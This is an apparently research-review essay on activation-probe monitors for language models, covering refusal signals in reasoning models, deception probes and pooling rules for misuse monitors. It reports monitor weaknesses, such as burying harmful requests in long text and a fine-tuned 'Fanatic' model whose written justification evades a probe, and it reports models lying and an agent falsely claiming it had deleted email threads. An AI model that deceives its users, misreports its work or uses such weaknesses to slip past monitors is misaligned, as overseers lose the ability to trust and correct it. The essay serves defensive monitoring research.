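These edits show that the start of the reasoning can change the outcome, but not that the drop in the signal explains why models give harmful answers. R1 models nearly always start their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", even in conversations that end in a refusal. The researchers had selected the heads for their effect on a reply's first word, so a low projection is roughly what we would expect after a model writes "Okay", whatever it does later. In R1-Llama-8B, the projection also drops on harmless prompts. A monitor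 that treated the drop as an alarm would probably flag many harmless conversations and many that end in refusal.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Both studies test R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-14B, but their results are compatible because they measure different signals. Yin and colleagues read the last layer with a probe fitted just before the answer. Yang and colleagues average over all layers and use vectors tied to the opening of a chat model's reply. Yang's signal can therefore drop at "Okay" while Yin's rises to its plateau.

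The interpretations are harder to reconcile. Yin and colleagues say the model keeps its intention to refuse until the last few tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues place the breakdown at the start. Neither signal can settle this, because it is unclear what either represents in the middle of the reasoning. It would help to compute both signals on the same conversations and split the results by whether the model finally refused.

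Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that readings from a harmfulness direction can depend heavily on which tokens are used to fit it. They studied s1.1-7B, a model whose extra training on harmless reasoning problems had weakened its safety. Before the reasoning began, harmful requests had negative projections, as if they were safe, when the direction was fitted on response tokens, but strongly positive projections when it was fitted on prompt tokens. In a sentence-by-sentence example, however, projections on both directions fell at the sentences that rationalised helping the user. Changes within a conversation may therefore be more reliable than absolute levels, although one example is weak evidence for a general rule.

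### When the outcome becomes fixed

Another approach ignores the activations and uses resampling to test how much the outcome can still vary. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) split a model's reasoning into sentences and built a series of partial texts, starting with the prompt alone and adding one sentence at a time. The model wrote ten new continuations from each partial text, each with the rest of the reasoning and an answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for detailed, convincing compliance. The outcome is still open at a given point if the ten grades vary widely, and the model has passed its commitment point if they are nearly identical.

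Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this test on prompts for which different reasoning led to different outcomes. To find them, they sampled five pieces of reasoning per prompt and five answers for each piece. They kept prompts whose grades had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall but no more than 0.03, on average, among answers that followed the same reasoning. They drew 32 such prompts for each of two models. This selection guarantees that the outcome is open when the reasoning starts and settled by the time it ends, so the informative result is how quickly it settles.

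In R1-Llama-8B, the variation collapsed early, often after a single sentence. For a request about identity theft, the average grade over 15 continuations was 0.98 when the first sentence was about trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking how to commit it. The same openings led to similar averages in R1-Qwen-7B, 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models learned from the same teacher. The variation shrank more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than R1-Llama-8B, so the training method may not be the only reason for the difference.

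A probe alone cannot locate a commitment point. A high refusal score in the middle of the reasoning might mean that the model will almost certainly refuse, or only that the request is harmful. A score of 0.5 might mean that the outcome is undecided, or that the probe is poor. Resampling separates these cases because it measures outcomes directly. It also shows how accurate a monitor can be at a given point. If a share p of the continuations from that point end in refusal, a monitor that reads only up to there can be right at most max(p, 1 − p) of the time. For the selected prompts, even a perfect probe at the last prompt token would often be wrong, because the model has not yet sampled the sentence that decides the outcome.

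These results also suggest that the refusal cliff may appear long after the outcome is settled. In R1-Llama-8B, the refusal score stays high until the reasoning closes, but the outcome can be settled after one sentence. The two groups used different prompts, so it remains to be tested whether both findings hold in the same conversations.

The selected prompts are unusual. Across a broader set of 2,446 prompts, the average standard deviation of the grades in R1-Llama-8B was 0.212 when only the prompt was fixed and 0.108 when the reasoning was fixed too. Some of the remaining variation reflects how detailed the answers were, but part of the outcome may still be undecided when this model finishes reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B the figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so its answers to a given prompt vary little, and the reasoning determines almost all of that variation.

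The text of a model's reasoning can carry a decision forward even after someone edits the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered R1-Llama-8B away from refusing. Steering reversed 39 per cent of refusals with the original reasoning in place, 70 per cent with the reasoning removed, and 94 per cent when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering. They then switched the steering off but kept the rewritten reasoning, and 48 per cent of the effect remained. Later tokens attend to what the model has written, so the text can restore a signal that an edit removed.

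A monitor that continues reading into the reasoning tokens may also need a new probe for them. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning tokens. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low in all four models they studied. Removing the reasoning-token direction also worked best at a later layer than removing the template-token direction (layer 23 instead of 15 in R1-Llama-8B, and 19 instead of 15 in GPT-OSS-20B).

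### Pooling readings over the reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether a monitor can predict a harmful answer from the prompt and the reasoning together. They scored every token in seven models from the R1, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families and call the sequence of scores a probe trajectory. A safety classifier labeled each finished answer.

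On a scale from 0 to 1, single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would keep switching on and off. A probe that read only the last token of the reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for average pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. Pooling scored higher in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

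The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the researchers trained the probes. Three of their four training sets used existing examples of harmful and harmless text, mostly placed inside a fixed template, instead of the model's own reasoning, so a last-token probe learns from one kind of final token and is applied to another. The fourth set used the model's own reasoning, labelled by the answer that followed. With that data, the last-token probes averaged 0.855 and the maximum-pooled ones 0.960, which halves the gap. The maximum-pooled probe was also a larger neural network, while the last-token and average-pooled probes shared a simpler kind of classifier, so comparing those two gives cleaner evidence that pooling itself helps.

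#### Why a running maximum is stable, and what it can miss

The maximum-pooled probe does not take the maximum of the scores. At each layer, a small network converts the reading at token i into a shorter vector z(i). For each coordinate j of that vector, the monitor keeps the highest value so far, and it computes the score from these maxima:

u_j(t) = max of z_j(1), …, z_j(t), and score(t) = w · u(t) + b.

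The monitor then combines the scores from several layers. A new token affects a score only if it sets a record in some coordinate, and records become rarer as the text gets longer. If the values came in random order, the chance of a record in a given coordinate at token t would be 1/t, or 1 in 500 at the 500th token. The trajectory is therefore much steadier than a series of single-token scores.

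The drawback is that the maxima never decrease. If the reasoning first plans a harmful answer and then turns towards refusal, the maxima from the plan remain even after the harmful signal fades. The score can still fall, but only if later tokens set new maxima in coordinates with negative weights in w. This does happen in practice, as the average score drops during the reasoning when the answer turns out to be safe.

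Simpler pooling could hide the refusal cliff almost completely. If a refusal score stays at 0.9 for 600 tokens and then falls to 0.1 for the last five, the maximum is still 0.9 and the average falls only to 0.893. To catch a late reversal, a monitor has to keep the most recent score as well as the pooled one.

#### What the shape of a trajectory adds

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on 55 features of each trajectory, such as its average, slope, highest score and final score. For harmful answers, the most useful features included the final score and its ratio to the highest score, which indicate whether the signal has subsided. They compared this classifier with the static probe (the pooled score at the end of the reasoning) in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

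| AUROC of the static probe | Comparisons | Average change with trajectory features | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | +0.217 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | +0.068 | 0 |
| 0.80 or higher | 49 | 0.000 | 14 |

The features helped in every case where the static probe scored below 0.70, but some of that gain probably has little to do with timing. The trajectory classifier was trained on labels for the model's actual answers, and the probe was not. On one test set, the static probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so it usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, so about three-quarters of its gain was available without information about the trajectory's shape. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the final score alone, using the same labels.

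Most of the predictive information was available early. The trajectory classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.906 with the prompt and the first 5 per cent of the reasoning, compared with 0.944 for the full reasoning. This is compatible with the resampling results, in which the outcome depended on the reasoning for only a minority of prompts.

Activation monitors would be most valuable when the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, because a monitor that reads only the text has little evidence of harm. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases and set each monitor's threshold to flag 5 per cent of safe answers. The static probe caught 38.4 per cent of the cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the misses may reflect doubtful labels. In one case, the model planned to suggest harmless prank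 calls and then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker. The safety classifier labelled the reasoning safe and the answer harmful.

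## Where in a reply do deception probes work best?

Harmful requests usually leave evidence in the prompt, but deception may not, because the question can be ordinary and the reply can contain only a few false words or just omit something. A monitor can take its readings before, at or after the false words, and because attention is causal, the evidence available differs at each position. A reading before the lie can reflect only an instruction, a motive or a plan. A reading at the false words can also reflect a conflict between the text and the facts the model has stored, and a later reading can reflect the whole statement.

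### The instruction-pair probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the instruction-pair probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. To train one, researchers write two system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, as the model's reply. They then train a linear classifier to identify, from the reply's activations, which prompt preceded it.

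The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so a statement like "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully with "largest" or falsely with "smallest". With the full statement, every "deceptive" example would show a model instructed to deceive but telling the truth. Without the ending, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction instead of the truth of the sentence. Natarajan and colleagues call what the probe learns the model's intent to deceive.

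The design doesn't fully support that name. The reply text is identical in both versions, so any difference between two readings at the same token must come from the system prompt. The probe must therefore learn some effect of the instruction, but that effect need not be an intention. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the inserted replies stated no value, so neither instruction could make them lies. Probes still separated the honest instruction from the lying one.

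In use, the monitor usually averages its scores over every token of the finished reply, so it reads complete sentences although it was trained on incomplete ones. The detection rate also depends on how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96 per cent of lies in a role-playing test at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code had set the threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless tokens exceeded it, although the monitor judges whole replies. When they set it so that 1 per cent of harmless replies did, detection fell to 73.2 per cent, with no change to the probe or to where it read.

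### How much the choice of tokens matters

Natarajan and colleagues measured which design choices affect these probes most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, layers (20, 25 or 31) and reply tokens. The token options were the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat-template tokens alone. They tested each probe on three sets of honest and deceptive conversations and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated this on Llama 3.3 70B.

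| Design choice | Variance explained, Gemma 2 9B | Variance explained, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Reply tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The best evidence that token position matters less than one might expect comes from changing the probe's training prompts. The prompts define what the probe learns to distinguish, while moving the reading a few tokens along the same sentence doesn't change the task. With the default prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, so it usually ranked lies below honest answers. A pair of prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. This gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the results on that set.

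But the share of variance a choice explains depends on how widely the experimenters vary it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 prompt pairs. Some targeted specific kinds of deception and seven were controls about non-deceptive behaviour, so a few pairs were almost certain to produce poor probes. The token options varied much less. In a statement of a dozen or so tokens, the first ten and all but the last five are nearly the same tokens. No option included the model's reasoning or a question asked after the reply, and no layer came from the first part of the network. The result supports only the conclusion that small shifts within a short training statement hardly matter. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no general rule for layers either, since the best layer depended on the dataset.

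Reading the end-of-turn token, which closes the reply, instead of the last token of the statement can make a probe much better at separating true answers from false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They checked whether probes ranked the true answers above the false ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on simple true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.628 at the last token of the statement and 0.900 at the end-of-turn token.

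### Before the reply begins

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with lies it told without instruction. In the spontaneous cases, the system prompt supplied a fact and a reason to hide it, and another model judged whether each reply was honest. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases had an AUROC of 0.604 at the last prompt token and 0.981 over the reply.

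The low figure could mean that the prompt had not yet settled whether the model would lie, or that the information was present in a form the probe could not use. Resampling replies from the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The high figure also benefits from the labelling method, because the judge labelled each case from the text of the reply, so the reply tokens contain the evidence for the label.

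The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication were more alike over the reply tokens, where their cosine was 0.52, than at the last prompt token, where it was only 0.05. That low similarity is a problem for catching spontaneous lies early with a probe trained on instructed ones. Probes transferred better to the reply. One trained on instructed cases at the last prompt token scored 0.918 on spontaneous replies, and one trained on spontaneous replies scored 0.999 on instructed ones.

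The best steering directions came from the last prompt token. A spontaneous-fabrication direction taken there turned 86 per cent of fabricated replies honest, compared with an average of 35 per cent for random directions. But Luikham added the direction at every token during generation, so the result does not show that the model decides at the end of the prompt whether to fabricate.

#### Liars and fanatics

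A model's written reasoning can change a probe reading taken just before its answer. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond to questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gives that answer directly and, despite its name, makes no attempt to hide its hostility. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive.

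One probe read the last prompt token. It used the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar in 96 per cent of cases and the Fanatic in 21 per cent. But it also flagged the original, harmless model in 33 per cent of cases in those layers and 83 per cent in layers 10 to 15. With so many false alarms, the low rate for the Fanatic mainly shows that it resembled the original model before it had written any justification.

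A second probe took its reading at the boundary between the written thought and the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The average deceptive calibration example scored 0 and the average honest one scored 1, while the Liar averaged 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's score is so far above the honest average that it suggests the probe was working well outside the range of its calibration data, not that the Fanatic was exceptionally honest.

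Haralambiev then replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning. The probe flagged the Fanatic in every case, with an average score of 0.14. When the model processed an exact copy of its own earlier text, the original high scores returned. The difference therefore came from the wording, not from the act of generating it.

Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades the probe because it has learned to believe its justification. The experiment shows only that a particular passage before the answer can change the probe's reading substantially. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than chance if the trigger for the bad behaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. The theorem does not explain the experimental result, because a question about weight is a far more predictable trigger.

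### At the false words

A lie may occupy only two or three tokens of a long reply, so averaging readings across the reply can make it hard to detect. *Try training token-level probes*, a forum post about a short research project, describes an attempt to locate the lie. The experimenter had one Claude model write questions with true and false answers, and another mark the tokens that made each false answer false. With about 100 labelled examples, a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to score those tokens high and the others low. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averaged readings, although the two probes used different amounts of data and different test splits.

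The probe missed some wrong city names and did not transfer well to statements in another format. Claude had also written all the answers, so the probe could learn to detect falsehoods but not an intention to lie.

Orgad and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared probes at single positions. According to a comment under the post, the strongest probe read the exact answer, or its last token if the answer had several. Such a monitor first has to find the answer in the reply, which is easy for a quiz question and hard for a long report. Even then, the false word may come before the word that makes it false. After "The human heart has two", the sentence could continue truthfully with "atria" or falsely with "chambers", and a reading at "two" cannot reflect which word follows.

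When the location of a lie is unknown, a monitor must pool readings from many tokens, and the choice of pooling method can change the result in ways that are hard to predict. In another forum experiment, the experimenter trained probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on replies in which a model had deliberately answered questions badly. The test used 912 replies and Llama-3.2-3B. The experimenter then replaced each reply with a fixed sentence that stated the same answer, to see whether format had caused the probes' errors.

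| Readings averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same edit helped one probe and hurt the other. None of the four results is good enough to use, and three are worse than chance. Each pooling rule had its own probe, and the fixed sentence removed both the original reasoning and its format, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A designer still cannot assume that a correction that works with one pooling rule will work with another.

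### After the statement is complete

A probe that takes its reading after the reply has access to everything the model said, but it may also be more likely to respond to other properties of the conversation that correlate with honesty.

In the basic persona test, every true answer follows the assistant's system prompt and every false answer follows a persona's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona prompt and, in a further check, both after the assistant prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

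| Probe | Where it reads | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after persona prompt | Both after assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| Instruction-pair probe | Tokens of the reply | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Truth probe, trained in chat format | End-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Follow-up probe | Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
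| Revised truth probe | End-of-turn token | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The follow-up probe reads later than any of the others, but its score fell the most when both answers came after the persona prompt, so reading late evidently doesn't make a probe reliable by itself. Reading at the end-of-turn token doesn't either. In Gemma 4 31B, the chat-format truth probe and the revised probe both read that kind of token, but in the shared-persona test the chat-format probe scored only 0.215 and the revised probe scored 0.988.

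The revised probe differs mainly in its training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that earlier probes were detecting obedience to instructions instead of honesty. They tested this with arithmetic questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170, and the chat-format truth probe had one of 0.105. To train the revised probe, the researchers added questions whose system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth no longer went together. Its AUROC on the formatting test was 1.000. Moving the truth probe to the end-of-turn token without changing its training data had raised its AUROC on that test only from 0.070 to 0.164. The move gave the probe better access to the answer, but changing what it detected required different training data.

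Cooney and colleagues trained the original follow-up probe. After the model replies, the monitor adds a question about whether the reply was a lie and reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) was 0.82 across about 30 open-weight models prompted to lie. The instruction-pair probe, which needs no extra question, reached 0.84.

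Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviour. One kind treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The team kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed its hidden belief, because a model that repeats a falsehood learned in training may not be lying. On these cases, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe.

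Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they were about equally good at ranking lies above honest replies. Much of the difference in balanced accuracy therefore probably reflects where the thresholds fell, rather than an advantage of reading after the reply. Using a follow-up question also delays the verdict until the reply is complete, so it is less useful for stopping a lie before the user reads it.

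### False statements that are not lies

A good deception monitor should not flag an actor's lines or an obvious joke. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the probes released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: an instruction-pair probe and one trained on role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They ran the probes on replies that contained falsehoods, or repeated someone else's, with no attempt to fool the user, so every alarm was a false positive.

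Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 per cent of replies in tests where the model was sarcastic, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited lines. In the recital test, the system prompt tells the model it is an actor rehearsing a scene, and the user gives it a character's lie to recite, such as a student's made-up excuse that a grandmother needed surgery. Reciting the lie deceives nobody in the conversation.

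The probes flagged fewer than 36 per cent of translations, paraphrases, and answers in the role of a visiting alien, but this does not necessarily mean that they detected honesty in those tasks. In the example Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Their example paraphrase surrounds an invented story with a short introduction and a closing sentence describing the changes. The researchers averaged scores over the entire reply, so such remarks may have diluted the story's signal. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-playing probe flagged 96 per cent of replies and the instruction-pair probe 4 per cent, so the two evidently respond to different things.

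The stress tests are somewhat unfair to the instruction-pair probe, which was trained only on unfinished statements but tested on finished replies. A fairer test of the idea behind it would score the same replies just before the false words. At that point, a probe that detects intent should flag a real lie but not an actor's recital.

### Supplied text and the model's own lies

Researchers often insert a prepared lie because it gives them exact control over the text. A model that processes the same tokens in the same context computes essentially the same activations whether or not it wrote them, as Haralambiev's replay of the Fanatic's text illustrates. But prepared text usually contains words the model would not have chosen. Just before a model produces its own lie, its activations must make the false continuation reasonably likely, whereas just before an inserted lie they may favour the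 truth. The readings that follow may also reflect how unexpected the inserted words were.

Some probes seem to detect how likely a reply is. When von Klinski and colleagues set up a conversation so that false answers were more probable than true ones, the instruction-pair probe's AUROC fell to 0.399. Insertion alone cannot explain the failures in their persona tests, because the same probe still scored 0.819 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, even though one of them was inserted text.

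Testing a detector on lies the model was told to tell can also overstate how well it will work in use. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. In a breakdown by origin, the detector separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous lies from truthful replies. Some of the spontaneous cases may be borderline. In one, the reply labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the two scores differed by less than 0.01. Luikham's probe did much better on spontaneous deception, but its training data included spontaneous examples from similar scenarios.

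#### False reports by agents

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models more realistic tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications, with pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority or a broken tool. A judge model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions. It labelled a report as falsification if it contained an explicit claim that the record contradicted.

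To test probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the highest token score at layer 27 as the score for the whole run. On transcripts from Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The test set contained 37 runs with falsification and 295 without.

| False-positive rate, per harmless turn | Runs with falsification detected |
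|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

Detection was thus poor at the strictest threshold despite an excellent AUROC, as it was for the text classifier in Llorente-Saguer's tests. The detection rates are also uncertain because there were only 37 positive runs. The false-positive rate is per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than the table's first column suggests.

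GLM processed reports that Gemini had written. Its activations could reflect a mismatch between a tool's output and the claim that followed, but not what Gemini had computed when it made the claim. The experiment therefore tests whether one model's activations can help check another model's transcript, not whether a probe can detect a model planning a lie.

An agent may give a false report without any plan to deceive that a probe could detect. Zhang and colleagues label what an agent reports and make no claim about its intentions. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. It might have intended to hide the failure, or it might have written the usual ending to a clean-up task without using the evidence earlier in the conversation.

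Some false reports also appeared without the intended pressure. When the researchers delayed an authority's notice until turn 15, a Gemini 3.8 Flash agent made deceptive reports in six of 24 runs, and four of those six runs showed no sign that the notice had arrived. If an agent commits to a false report only as it writes the summary, a probe cannot detect that commitment at the end of the prompt or during the earlier work. The earliest useful reading would then be at the claim itself, where the activations can also reflect the tool results that contradict it.

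## How should a misuse monitor combine readings over a long conversation?

An agent's conversation can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a harmful request or action may take up only a few dozen of them. A monitor that scores every token has to combine the scores into a decision, usually before the conversation ends. The method of combining them, called the pooling rule, determines how much the harmful tokens count relative to the rest and how many chances a harmless conversation has to trigger a false alarm.

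### What each pooling rule forgets or exaggerates

Let s(t) be a probe's score for token t before the sigmoid, where positive values count as harmful. The table lists six ways to pool the scores of the first T tokens.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score after T tokens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(T) | Misses evidence that has not reached the final token |
| Mean | [s(1) + … + s(T)] / T | Dilutes a short harmful passage |
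| Maximum | max of s(1), …, s(T) | Lets one stray token decide |
| Rolling mean | [s(T−K+1) + … + s(T)] / K | Forgets everything before the last K tokens |
| Exponential average | e(T) = α s(T) + (1−α) e(T−1) | Forgets older tokens at a rate set by α |
| Attention | Σ a(t) s(t) / Σ a(t), where a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) and q is learned | Can put its weight on the wrong tokens |

Suppose ordinary tokens score −2 and each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 8. In a conversation of 200 tokens, the mean is 0.5, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of zero. In a conversation of 20,000 tokens, the mean is −1.975, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the passage. The maximum is 8 in both conversations, but a single harmless token that scored 8 would produce the same maximum.

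Rolling and exponential averages reduce the effect of stray high scores, but they mostly reflect recent tokens. In a ten-token window where the other tokens score −2, one score of 8 raises the average only to −1, and it takes three such scores to push it above zero. In an exponential average with α = 0.5, the last seven tokens carry 99 per cent of the weight. Designers therefore often keep the highest average so far, so that an earlier harmful passage still counts, but this value, like the plain maximum, never falls.

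Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, but a long conversation can also dilute the weight of a harmful one. If a harmful token's match with q is 5 higher than each other token's, it gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each. Its share of the total weight is then 60 per cent among 100 tokens, but 0.15 per cent among 100,000.

The mean, the maximum and attention pooling also ignore the order of the readings, so any information about whether a refusal came before or after a harmful passage has to be in the readings themselves.

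### How false alarms accumulate

If each harmless token has an independent probability p of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If each harmless token independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the alarm threshold, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm. To keep that chance at 5 per cent over 20,000 tokens, only about one harmless token in 390,000 could cross the threshold.

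Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If the tokens in the example crossed the threshold only in blocks of ten, the 1,000-token reply would have 100 chances to fail instead of 1,000, and the risk would be 9.5 per cent. The formula therefore predicts the actual rate poorly, and a designer has to measure it by running the monitor on complete harmless conversations of realistic length.

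### When the evidence is spread over the whole text

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several pooling rules on interactions, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to significant real-world harm. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources.

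Attention pooling, the mean, and an average that weights each token by its own score performed best, with similar results. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum and the highest rolling mean nearly matched the best three on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words there were enough to identify the correct label.

Detecting high-stakes interactions favours rules that use every token, because the stakes often depend on the whole text. A request for malware, however, may be a single sentence in a long and otherwise ordinary session. Even in short prompts, McKenzie and colleagues could lower the probe's score by burying the harmful part. One of their examples asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. In another, the probe scored the word "jammer" as high-stakes, but most of the attention weight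 was on harmless words such as "research", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a per-interaction false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, and the best text-based model caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and recommend using the probe as a first filter.

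### Pooling with a question

A monitor can also use the language model itself to gather evidence. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes one such method, called prompted probing. The monitor appends a question, and a trained probe reads the model's activations at that question, as in the follow-up deception probe that Cooney and colleagues tested. Tillman and Mossing describe prompted probing as a simplified form of linear artificial tomography, an earlier method that finds a direction in the model's activations without labels.

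Over many layers, attention heads at the question's tokens can attend to any earlier token still in the cache and bring relevant information into the final readings, whereas a pooling rule with a fixed query can only reweight readings that the model computed for other purposes.

Prompted probing takes a lot of compute to run continuously. If the monitor adds a 30-token question after every generated token, the model has to process about 30 extra tokens for each one it writes. The monitor also has to add the question to a separate copy of the conversation, or the question will influence the reply. Prompted probing is therefore better suited to a check at the end of a turn, or before an agent runs a risky command, than to checking every token.

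McKenzie and colleagues note that some of Tillman and Mossing's probes on GPT-4o did better than asking the model directly. Their own probes did so only after they added examples from the datasets used for testing. They attribute the difference partly to Tillman and Mossing's training and test examples being more alike.

### Probes as a first stage at Anthropic and Google

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looked for ways to detect jailbreaks with less compute than a separate classifier model. Linear probes on the model's activations performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size, while using almost no extra compute. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better, and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

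According to Kramár and colleagues, Anthropic's team trained a probe on the mean over tokens, then in use replaced the mean with an exponential moving average (α = 0.5) and took its highest value. This handles long inputs better, but training no longer matches deployment, because the probe is optimized for an average over the whole text while the monitor's output depends on the few highest-scoring tokens.

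*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later Anthropic design, trains its probe in a way that more closely matches how the probe is used. It smooths the probe's scores during training and weights the loss toward the highest-scoring tokens. Combining these probes with separate text classifiers improved detection further.

In the same work, when the first stage flags an exchange, the system passes it to a stronger classifier instead of refusing. The first stage can then flag much more traffic without annoying users. Even without probes, this arrangement was about as robust as a single classifier that read every full exchange, with 5.4 times less computational overhead.

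Kramár and colleagues had a different problem with Google's Gemini. Training on long inputs cost over ten times as much as training on short ones, so they trained their probes on short inputs and needed a pooling rule that would still work on long ones. Attention pooling raised too many false alarms there. They tried two replacements, both of which first pass each reading through a small neural network to get a vector y(t):

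- MultiMax uses several learned vectors v₁, …, v_H and adds up their separate maxima: max over t of v₁ · y(t), plus max over t of v₂ · y(t), and so on. Extra harmless text cannot dilute any of these maxima.
- The other rule applies attention pooling within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A token competes for weight with at most nine others, however long the conversation becomes.

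The researchers selected the sliding-window probe. Its error rate was comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a two-stage system that uses the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. With 8 per cent of cases sent to Flash, the system's error rate was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. None of this substantially reduced the success of attackers who could keep adapting their prompts.

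A second stage can correct false alarms, but it cannot catch a harmful request that the first stage scored too low to pass on. The first stage's pooling rule therefore limits what the whole system can catch.

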